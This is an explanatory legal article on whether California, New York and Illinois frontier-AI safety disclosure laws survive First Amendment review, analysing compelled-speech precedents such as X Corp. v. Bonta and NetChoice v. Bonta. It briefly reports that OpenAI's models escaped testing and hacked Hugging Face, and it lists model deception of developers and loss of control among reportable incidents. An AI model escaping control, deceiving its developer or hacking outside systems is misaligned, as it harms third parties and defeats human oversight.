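# First Amendment challenges to mandatory AI safety reports and transparency laws in the United States

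## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and why does the First Amendment apply?

Three US states have passed laws requiring the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to report on the dangers of their own systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as the third state law of this type and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Congress has passed no counterpart. Tam's November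 2026 survey of the field, *United States*, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, but none has become law.

These statutes work mainly through disclosure and do not set an acceptable level of risk. A developer must publish a document describing how it handles the worst risks, report on each new model, and notify officials of serious incidents. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, also protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, so a duty to publish raises a constitutional question, unlike a duty to install a lock. Courts answer it with one of three tests, which differ so much in strictness that the choice of test often decides the case.

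### Whom the laws cover

The three statutes share most of their definitions nearly word for word. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The same figures appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Akerman estimated in 2026 that the Illinois thresholds cover perhaps a dozen companies,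 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

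### The duties, one by one

The main duty applies to large developers, each of which must write, publish on its website and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. California and Illinois require the developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

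Developers decide the substance of their frameworks. No statute dictates where a threshold must lie or which safeguard must go with it, and a developer that set a lax threshold and described it honestly would appear to satisfy the text. The state requires developers to address listed topics and publish their frameworks, and it penalizes them for departing from what they have published. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

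Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, plus the developer's website and a means of contact. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that leading developers already issue with their models. The items required of every developer resemble a product label, while the additional items convey a large developer's evaluation of how dangerous its product might be. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from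 published documents, provided that they describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers must also disclose some information to officials rather than the public. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which cover four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and, even if no one is harmed, a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that evades controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident report must contain the date, a short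 plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, so the developer has to classify the event as well as describe it. All three states exempt these filings from their public-records laws. Whether a confidential filing burdens speech as much as a public one is a separate dispute.

The statutes also forbid some speech. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. The wording does not limit the ban to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well. Statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

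Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers the framework, the model reports, the internal-risk summaries and the ban on false statements, but not incident reporting, which is in another section of the act. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the law would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, according to Akerman. That objection is about workability, but the distinction between fact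 and judgment also matters a great deal in First Amendment cases.

New York and Illinois also require a filing that California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners, offices and contact persons.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
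| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report with each model | Basic facts from all frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
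| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts, to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination, or of facts that support a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of facts that support a reasonable belief |
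| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| False or misleading safety statements | Unlawful, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly; summary and redacted report public within 30 days |
| Ownership and contact statement | None | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change |
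| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state, the attorney general brings the civil action for these penalties, and the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still publish a basic report and notify officials of incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it fails to do so. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the act's text, the 2028 date applies to the framework and the audit but not to incident reports or model reports. New York's list may grow, because its new office has power to consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

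Some of the companies covered by these duties support them. Akerman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while several trade groups fought it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This support does not protect the laws from constitutional challenge, because any covered developer can sue, and a trade association generally can sue on behalf of its members.

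### Why an order to publish is compelled speech

The leading case on this point is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina disclosure requirement for professional fundraisers. Before asking anyone for money, a fundraiser had to tell the potential donor what average share of its collections over the past year had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that making people say what they would not otherwise say changes the content of their speech, and that a law that dictates content must face demanding review.

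North Carolina replied that it was compelling only a fact. The Court found that this made no constitutional difference where the surrounding speech has full protection. For example, a law requiring anyone who speaks in favor of a government project to begin with the average cost overrun on similar projects would burden the speaker and tilt the debate, even if the figure were true. The state also argued that a fundraiser's pitch was commercial and deserved less protection. The Court answered that any commercial part was "inextricably intertwined" with the fully protected charitable appeal. It added that North Carolina had less burdensome options, since the state could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file and could prosecute fraud.

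Companies can invoke the same right. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Court stopped California from making a utility carry a consumer group's messages in its billing envelopes. An order to post a safety framework or a risk summary therefore triggers First Amendment review, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats this as settled. Many developers published such documents before any law required them, as the California and New York legislatures both noted in their findings. Review still applies because the statutes take away developers' freedom to drop a topic or stop publishing.

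This reasoning applies little or not at all to some of the duties. Requiring a company to follow its own framework, or to let an auditor see internal documents, regulates conduct, and courts generally allow conduct laws that burden speech only incidentally. The audit provision also regulates speech, because the company must publish a report of the audit.

### Commercial speech and the three tests

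*Riley* left open how courts should treat a compelled statement that stands apart from any fully protected message. For many business disclosures, the answer depends on whether the statement is commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech. At its core, commercial speech only proposes a commercial transaction, as an advertisement or a price list does. The Supreme Court has also defined it more broadly as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. In doubtful cases, courts consider whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond direct selling, so it is unclear whether an AI risk report qualifies. Such a report concerns a product, but it addresses the general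 public about public safety.

If the compelled statement is not commercial, the court will normally apply strict scrutiny, because a law that requires a company to say certain things regulates speech by its content. Laws rarely survive this test. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law is not narrowly tailored if a less restrictive measure would serve that interest as well.

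Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, using the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The court first checks that the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, since the state may ban misleading advertisements. The government must then have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court relaxed the last requirement in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), holding that the law must be a reasonable fit between means and ends but need not be the least restrictive means available. Whether a law survives this test often depends on the quality of the government's evidence.

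The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. Under *Zauderer* review, the required information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to a government interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. In the original case, the information concerned the terms of the lawyer's services. Most disclosure laws survive this review. Judges disagree about whether it applies beyond correcting misleading advertisements, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has applied it.

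### One rule under three tests

To fight obesity, New York City required chain restaurants to print the number of calories beside each dish on the menu, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule under *Zauderer* in 2009. The rule was easy to defend under that test. A calorie count is a measurable fact about the product, nobody seriously disputes how to calculate it, and it is obviously related to the city's interest in helping diners choose. Complying required a laboratory analysis and a new menu. The restaurants objected to putting calories ahead of other information about their food, but they did not deny that the numbers were factual, and their objection failed under such a lenient test.

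*Central Hudson* requires the city to prove more. Reducing obesity is a substantial interest, but the city must show that printing calorie counts directly advances it. If its studies find that diners order nearly the same meals when they see the counts, a judge may conclude that the rule does too little. The restaurants will also propose less burdensome measures, such as a leaflet on request or a poster by the till. The city can answer that the law requires only a reasonable fit between the rule and its goal, and either side could win.

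Under strict scrutiny, the city would probably lose on the same facts. A court might accept that public health is a compelling interest, but the city could collect the recipes, calculate the calories and publish the figures on its own website, much as *Riley* suggested that North Carolina publish the fundraisers' forms. That alternative makes it hard to call the order to the restaurants narrowly tailored. The rule also leaves out independent restaurants, whose food is just as fattening, and a judge may infer that the city did not consider the problem pressing. The rule would not survive just because the calorie counts are true, since *Riley* rejected that defense for fully protected speech.

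The wording of a disclosure rule also helps decide which test applies. If a city required menus to grade each dish for its danger to the heart, a restaurant could reasonably dispute the grades, which would depend on how much weight to give salt, fat and portion size, and on who is eating. The city would then struggle to call the disclosure purely factual and uncontroversial, and the rule would face one of the stricter tests. The AI statutes require both facts and judgments in a single document. A large developer's transparency report must give the model's release date and languages, and summarize the results of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk.

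## What did the Ninth Circuit decide about content-moderation reports in X Corp. v. Bonta?

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report to the state on how they police users' posts. California argued that the reports contained only facts about each company's own rules, but the judges held that they made companies give opinions on disputed political questions. Federal trial judges in those nine states must follow the decision, but judges in New York and Illinois need not.

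### What AB 587 required

Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587), which California enacted in September 2022, applied to social media companies with gross revenue of at least $100 million a year. Each company had to post its terms of service and explain how users could flag content and what might then happen to it. Twice a year, it had to send a report to the state's Attorney General, who had to publish the reports in a searchable database. A company that omitted or misstated required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

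Parts of the report were procedural. The company had to supply its current terms of service and any changes to them, and explain how its automated systems enforced the terms, when a human stepped in, and how it handled user complaints.

The dispute was about categories of content listed in the law: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Lawmakers later added the distribution of controlled substances. A company had to state whether its terms defined each category, give any definitions, and describe any policies intended to address the categories. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged under them, how many it had removed or demoted, how often users had viewed and shared those posts, and how many of its decisions it had reversed on appeal.

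AB 587 did not require companies to remove any particular content or to adopt any of the listed categories. California relied heavily on both points in its defense.

### The trial judge's reasoning

X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California denied it on 28 December 2023 in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2023). He considered the posted terms of service separately from the reports. He treated the terms as commercial speech because they tell potential customers about a product, they form part of a transaction, and companies usually publish them anyway. He then applied *Zauderer* review and found the requirement to post them likely valid.

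Judge Shubb accepted that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no particular economic motive to write them. He still applied *Zauderer* review because the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, the appeals courts for Texas and Florida among other states, had recently done so for disclosure laws he found "strikingly similar".

The reports passed that test. Judge Shubb considered them purely factual, since a company had only to identify its existing policies and supply objective data about its own actions. He also considered them uncontroversial, because a disclosure does not become controversial just by relating to a controversial subject. X objected that tracking the required figures would cost a great deal. The judge agreed that the compliance burden looked substantial, but he held that the test concerns burdens on speech, and that a disclosure is unduly burdensome when it effectively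 rules out the speech it accompanies.

### Why the panel saw opinions

The appeals panel unanimously reversed on 4 September 2024. It faulted Judge Shubb for applying *Zauderer* review with almost no analysis of whether the reports were commercial speech. In the panel's view, this relaxed test is an exception within commercial speech law, so it does not apply to a compelled noncommercial statement, even if the statement is factual.

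The panel concluded that the category reports were not commercial speech. They did not propose a transaction, which California appeared to concede. Earlier Ninth Circuit cases had also treated targeted sales solicitations, contract negotiations and retail product warnings as commercial speech, but the panel explained that all of these communicate the terms of an actual or potential deal. The panel said a category report expresses a view about those terms, because it conveys whether the company believes that certain kinds of speech should be defined and forbidden. The reports were also not advertisements, and they did more than repeat existing commercial speech, so the panel saw no economic motive for their content.

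The panel's most important step was to distinguish a company's policy from its opinions about that policy. It accepted that existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but held that a company's opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, are "different in character and kind". Its examples of protected opinion were whether a company would treat a post quoting campus-protest rhetoric as hate speech, or a post about election fraud as misinformation. These examples overstate what a report would contain, because AB 587 did not require rulings on individual posts. However, a detailed definition of misinformation would often show how the company would rule on such posts.

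California described the law as a transparency measure about a product. The panel replied that the relevant question was what the law required companies to disclose. It reasoned that if every disclosure that might interest a customer were commercial speech, a state could order a social media company to publish its managers' political affiliations, since some users would care about them.

The panel applied strict scrutiny because the provisions regulated speech based on its content, which California did not contest. It also allowed X to bring a facial challenge because every covered company had to report on the same contentious categories.

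The court then found that the law was not narrowly tailored to California's stated goal of helping consumers choose where to get and share news. It suggested that consumers would still learn something useful if a company disclosed whether it moderated certain categories of content but did not define them, or released a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals.

The panel's discussion of tailoring takes up about a page and gives limited guidance. California did not argue that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny, so the panel had no opposing argument to answer. It did not decide whether consumer transparency is a compelling interest, and it declined to say whether the alternatives it suggested would be constitutional. One of them, requiring a company to state only whether it moderates misinformation, seems to conflict with the panel's earlier point that a company reveals its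 opinion even by reporting that it has chosen not to define a category.

### What the panel struck and what it left alone

| Provision of AB 587 | What the company had to provide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Section 22676 | Terms of service, posted for users | X did not appeal; still in force |
| Section 22677(a)(1) and (2) | Current terms and changes, in the report | Panel did not decide; still in force |
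| Section 22677(a)(3) | Whether the terms define each listed category, and the definitions | Likely unconstitutional |
| Section 22677(a)(4)(A) | Existing policies intended to address the listed categories | Likely unconstitutional |
| Section 22677(a)(4)(B) to (E) | How automated systems, user complaints and removals work; languages in which the terms are unavailable | Panel did not decide; still in force |
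| Section 22677(a)(5) | Counts of flagged posts and of the action taken on them | Likely unconstitutional |

The panel did not approve the surviving provisions. It expressly left open what should happen to the rest of the reporting section if the category provisions fell, which neither side had briefed. It also did not rule on the posting duty, because X had dropped its objection to that duty on appeal. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, argues that the posting duty has serious constitutional defects too.

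States can take some encouragement from the opinion, mainly from how the panel distinguished the Texas and Florida laws. Texas required platforms to disclose how they moderate content and to publish high-level statistics, and Florida required them to publish their moderation standards. Neither state named controversial categories, and the panel said that the rulings on those laws might be relevant to the provisions it had left undecided. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments on other grounds. Florida required "detailed definitions" of a platform's standards, so a platform with a rule against hate speech would have had to publish its definition there too. On the panel's reasoning, the difference was that California's legislature had chosen the topics.

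### California's best reply

The California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* (2024) argued that AB 587 only made companies report facts about policies they had adopted voluntarily. Companies had to give definitions only if their terms contained them, so a report would add nothing to the posted terms, and the law did not ask for a company's reasons. The state also argued that the number of posts a company has classified as hate speech is a fact, even though classifying a post may take judgment. It contrasted AB 587 with a law challenged by a bookseller in the Fifth Circuit, which made vendors rate books for sexual content. Had the vendors only needed to count the books they had already rated, the state said, their disclosure would have been purely factual. The brief also noted that X had filed its first report in January 2024 and had not identified any statement in it that conflicted with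 the company's mission.

On the central point, the panel wrote in a footnote that it was "immaterial or at least non-dispositive" that the law required a company to convey its position only if it already had one. The panel considered the speech non-commercial in either case; a belief does not become commercial speech just because the company has written it into a policy.

This answer is convincing for companies with no relevant policy. A platform whose terms do not mention misinformation would have to tell the state so, and the Attorney General would publish the admission. The panel noted that such a company would face criticism for moderating too little, while one with a strict definition would face criticism from the other side. The panel also objected that companies with policies must recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State", which a company that posts its own terms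 does not have to do.

California had the better argument about what AB 587 said. The panel's distinction between a policy and the reasons for it would justify striking down a law that required companies to give reasons, but AB 587 required definitions, existing policies and totals. The panel therefore had to infer an opinion from the definitions themselves. It gave the totals almost no separate attention, treating them as part of the same problem because they used the same categories. A federal judge in New York later accepted much the same argument as California's.

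### The settlement

The panel sent the case back for Judge Shubb to issue the injunction and decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without the three category provisions. The parties settled in February 2025, before he had to rule on that question. According to Courthouse News, their agreement declared that the three provisions violate the First Amendment, both facially and as applied to X, and the state agreed to pay almost $350,000 in attorneys' fees. Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* explains that X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law in return. The Attorney General's office said that it would enforce the remaining requirements.

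The court entered final judgment on 4 March 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out*. Because of the settlement, the Supreme Court could no longer review the panel's reasoning in this case, and no appeals court ruled on the surviving provisions.

### New York's version of the law

New York passed a very similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in 2024. It requires the same kind of twice-yearly report, with categories that include hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and it carries the same maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation per day. X sued in June 2025, the week the law took effect, in *X Corp. v. James*, and called the law a "carbon copy" of AB 587 (Fortune, 2025).

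On 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed X's challenge to New York's content-moderation disclosure law (Stempel 2026). According to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law*, he held that the disclosures were commercial speech because they concern the terms of the transaction between a platform and its users. He found them purely factual and uncontroversial, applied *Zauderer* review and upheld the law.

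Although Judge Cronan reached a different result from the Ninth Circuit panel, he agreed that if a law required a company to disclose its opinions about its moderation policies, or its reasons for adopting them, the compelled speech would not be commercial. But New York's act requires a company to report whether its current terms define a category and, if so, how. Relying on that plain text, he read the requirement as a question about a contract, whereas the panel had read nearly the same words in California's law as a question about the company's politics.

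A trial court's decision cannot create a conflict between appeals courts. It is unclear whether X has appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. If that court upheld the law, its decision would conflict with the Ninth Circuit's, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the question.

The Second Circuit also has a related case, *Volokh v. James*, about a separate New York law on hateful conduct online. In 2023 a trial judge in that case found the compelled speech non-commercial, and X cited that ruling in its California appeal. In June 2026 New York's highest court answered a question about the same law. It said that platforms need not adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct and that the law therefore likely does not violate the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment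 Hurdle* (2026).

None of this changes the law in California. If the state requires a company to report its position on contested public questions under headings the state has chosen, the requirement compels non-commercial speech and must satisfy strict scrutiny, even if the company's own policies already state that position.

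## Why did the Ninth Circuit reject mandatory risk assessments in NetChoice v. Bonta?

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 16 August 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. Judge Milan Smith wrote for a three-judge panel that the requirement likely violated the First Amendment. The panel objected to making companies give opinions about risk and to making them judge which lawful speech was harmful and keep it from children. It did not say whether either objection would have been enough alone. The AI safety laws require opinions about risk but have little to do with judging lawful speech, so the precedent threatens them much more if the first objection is sufficient.

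### What a business had to assess

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, followed a British code of almost the same name. The California law covered businesses with online services that children under 18 were likely to use. A service could qualify if many children routinely used it or if it had features known to appeal to them, such as games and cartoons.

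Before offering a new service, product or feature to the public, a business had to write a "Data Protection Impact Assessment". The document had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from how the business managed data and answer eight questions where they applied. The panel treated most of these questions as being about content.

| Question in the assessment | The panel's view of it |
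|---|---|
| Could the design expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content? | About content |
| Could it lead to harmful contacts with other people? | About content |
| Could it let children witness, take part in or suffer harmful conduct? | About content |
| Could it let others exploit children through a harmful contact? | About content |
| Could the service's algorithms harm children? | Not classified |
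| Could its targeted advertising harm children? | About content |
| Does it use design features to increase or extend children's use? | About design; validity left open |
| Does it collect or process children's sensitive information, and why? | About data; validity left open |

The business then had to write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate each risk before children could reach the new feature. It had to review the assessment every two years and give the Attorney General a copy within five days of a request, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026). The state had to keep the assessments confidential. Violations of the Code carried penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional. A business in substantial compliance with the assessment duties had 90 days to fix any violation before the state could sue.

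### Why writing the assessment was speech

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal trial court in Northern California, issued a preliminary injunction against the whole Code. She found it hard to tell whether the Code regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed that it did and applied intermediate scrutiny. She thought the challenged provisions would fail even that test.

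On appeal, California argued that the assessments were incidental to its regulation of data collection, which is conduct. It also argued that they were an incentive, since a business that completed one earned the 90-day grace period, and that they did not make anyone express a message. The panel replied that the main effect of the assessment requirement was to compel speech, and that a state cannot avoid review of such a requirement by putting it in the same statute as rules about conduct. The panel also concluded that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential.

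California's lawyers suggested at oral argument that a company could assess the risk of exposure without saying what material was harmful. The panel answered with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the platform's profiling then shows the student more material on the subject. To decide whether this is a risk, the company has to decide which of that material harms children. It might have to consider a recovery forum, a news report about hospital admissions and a post that praises extreme thinness, and people would disagree about at least some of these.

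The example is persuasive for the questions about content but less so for the question about design features that extend use. A company can report that its videos play automatically, and that the feature exists to keep people watching, without taking a position on anyone's speech.

### Why the duty to reduce risk looked like censorship

The panel also objected to the mitigation plan. Before launch, a company had to plan how to keep children away from any content it had identified as harmful. The panel concluded that California had made companies "censors for the State". It cited *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* (1968), in which the Supreme Court applied First Amendment review to a city law that made cinemas tell officials whether films were suitable for children.

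California pointed out that the mitigation clause did not mention content and covered only risks from data management. But the Code defined those risks through the eight questions, so a company that found its recommendations could lead children to harmful content also had to plan to mitigate that risk.

A brief from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which the panel quoted, described how much material the assessment requirement could reach. Content that might distress a minor includes reporting on war, school shootings and teen suicide, online communities where children look for help with their mental health, and children's own posts about a breakup or a college rejection. The state had not told companies to remove any of this, but it had left them to decide what was potentially harmful, with penalties per child. The panel saw that delegation as an indirect form of censorship.

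### Why strict scrutiny applied, and what else the state could have done

The panel held that Judge Freeman should have applied strict scrutiny to the risk assessment requirement. It reasoned that the reports did not propose a transaction, were not advertisements, and covered controversial public questions as well as the company's own products. It also found that companies had no clear economic motive to write the reports, and that a company's opinions about its service are not commercial speech just because the service earns revenue. The panel ruled out *Zauderer* review because an opinion on how a service might expose children to harmful content is not "purely factual and uncontroversial".

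The panel then held that strict scrutiny applied because the duty both compelled speech with a particular message about controversial issues and enlisted private companies to censor speech based on its content.

California said it wanted to protect children from unwanted material, such as videos promoting self-harm. The panel assumed that this interest was compelling but named less restrictive options. The state could encourage companies to offer voluntary content filters and app blockers, teach parents and children to use them, and rely on existing criminal laws.

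The state also wanted companies to examine their data practices and designs before children came to harm, a goal that filters and criminal prosecutions do little to serve. The panel suggested a different disclosure law that would define data practices and product designs without reference to harmful content. It accepted that two of the assessment's eight questions were directly related to design and data, but found them too general to help a company identify which practices might hurt children. It also thought that keeping the assessments confidential reduced the burden on companies but prevented the public from learning how they used children's data.

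The court's suggestion of a narrower disclosure law matters for later cases because it implies that not every compelled product assessment is as suspect as this one.

### The broad reading: a state may not compel opinions about risk

A company challenging an AI safety law can cite the opinion in support of a broad rule. The panel's first reason for applying the First Amendment was that the Code required businesses to "opine on potential harm to children", and it turned to censorship after that. It later classified the "subjective opinions" that the Code compelled as non-commercial speech. Estimating the harm a product might do nearly always involves opinion, because someone has to decide which evidence counts, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

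Some commentators describe the ruling in these broad terms. Goldman (2024), who had filed a brief in the case, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the court had found it unconstitutional to require impact assessments before businesses change their websites. A commentary from the think tank AEI emphasizes that the reports themselves were compelled speech and unduly burdensome.

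*X Corp.* also supports this reading. AB 587 imposed no duty to mitigate, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny to its reports, so a reporting law can fail even if it doesn't require mitigation.

On the broad reading, compelled opinions about a company's own product are non-commercial speech, and SB 53 would be hard to defend. A large developer's published risk summary has to give its judgment on, for example, how much its model would help someone build a biological weapon. California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny to require that summary.

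### The narrow reading: a state may not make companies judge lawful speech

The best evidence for the narrow reading is the panel's response to a brief from the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology. The institute warned that such assessments are common and that striking this one down would endanger others, including those under California's general privacy law. The panel called the concern misguided. It wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks to the government "might not create a problem", but that this law did because it required companies to measure the risk of children seeing speech the state disfavored.

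Groups on opposite sides of the case both attributed the decision to the Code's focus on content. The ACLU (2024) welcomed it as a ruling against content-based burdens and said the court had made clear that privacy rules unrelated to content often do not violate the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had supported the Code, and its *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) traces the defect to the instruction to evaluate how data practices might lead children to harmful content.

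*X Corp.* also fits the narrow reading, because the categories in AB 587 are mostly lawful speech. Neither case involved a risk like an explosion or a data breach.

If the narrow reading of Bonta is right, the AI laws are much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer that tests whether its model can carry out a cyberattack or escape human control is assessing what the model does. Testing whether the model can help with weapons is closer to assessing speech, because the help may consist of text, and a developer could argue that reducing the risk means suppressing the model's answers. But the statutes address physical harm and damage on a very large scale, not text that might upset or corrupt readers.

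### Which reading is better

The narrow reading fits the opinion better. The panel considered whether its reasoning would extend to other risk assessments, said it did not have to, and identified the feature that made this one different. A court adopting the broad reading would have to find a reason to discount that passage.

California should not rely too heavily on the panel's remark that other laws "might not create a problem," because the wording is cautious and those laws were not before the court. The panel's comparison with the privacy law is also weaker than it looks. The only disclosure rule that the panel compared with the Code's assessments requires businesses handling the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year to report figures, such as how many people asked them to delete their data. Those figures are plainly factual, so requiring them is much easier to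 defend than requiring a forecast of harm. The same privacy law also tells regulators to require risk assessments, but the panel mentioned that instruction without analyzing it.

The narrow reading would defeat the argument that any compelled opinion about risk automatically triggers strict scrutiny. A court would still have to decide whether a developer's assessment is commercial speech, and whether it is controversial for reasons unrelated to censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that later Ninth Circuit decisions also treated scientific disputes over cancer warnings as controversies. They advise legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues, which would reduce the legal risk under either reading.

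### The second injunction and the second appeal

The 2024 panel lifted the injunction on most of the rest of the Code because Judge Freeman had not properly considered how those provisions would apply across all covered businesses. NetChoice then made a new argument to her, that the definition of a covered business depended on content and so the whole Code had to satisfy strict scrutiny. She agreed and blocked the whole Code again on 13 March 2025, as Inside Privacy's *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of the California Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) reports.

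The same three appeals judges reversed much of that order on 12 March 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, pointed out that the Code could cover a ride-hailing or ticketing app because many children used it, regardless of what it published. NetChoice had not shown how the Code would work across that range of businesses, so the panel lifted the injunction against the Code as a whole and against its age-estimation rule. It kept the injunction against several limits on the use of children's data and against the ban on "dark patterns" (interface designs that manipulate users' choices) because it found those rules too vague to tell businesses what they prohibited.

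The assessment duty was not part of the second appeal and remained blocked. In recounting the 2024 decision, the panel described the blocked provision as a requirement to "mitigate the risk that children are exposed to harmful material online". That wording slightly supports the narrow reading because it mentions mitigation and harmful material but not the compelled opinion. However, it is only a summary, and the panel was not asked to clarify the 2024 reasoning.

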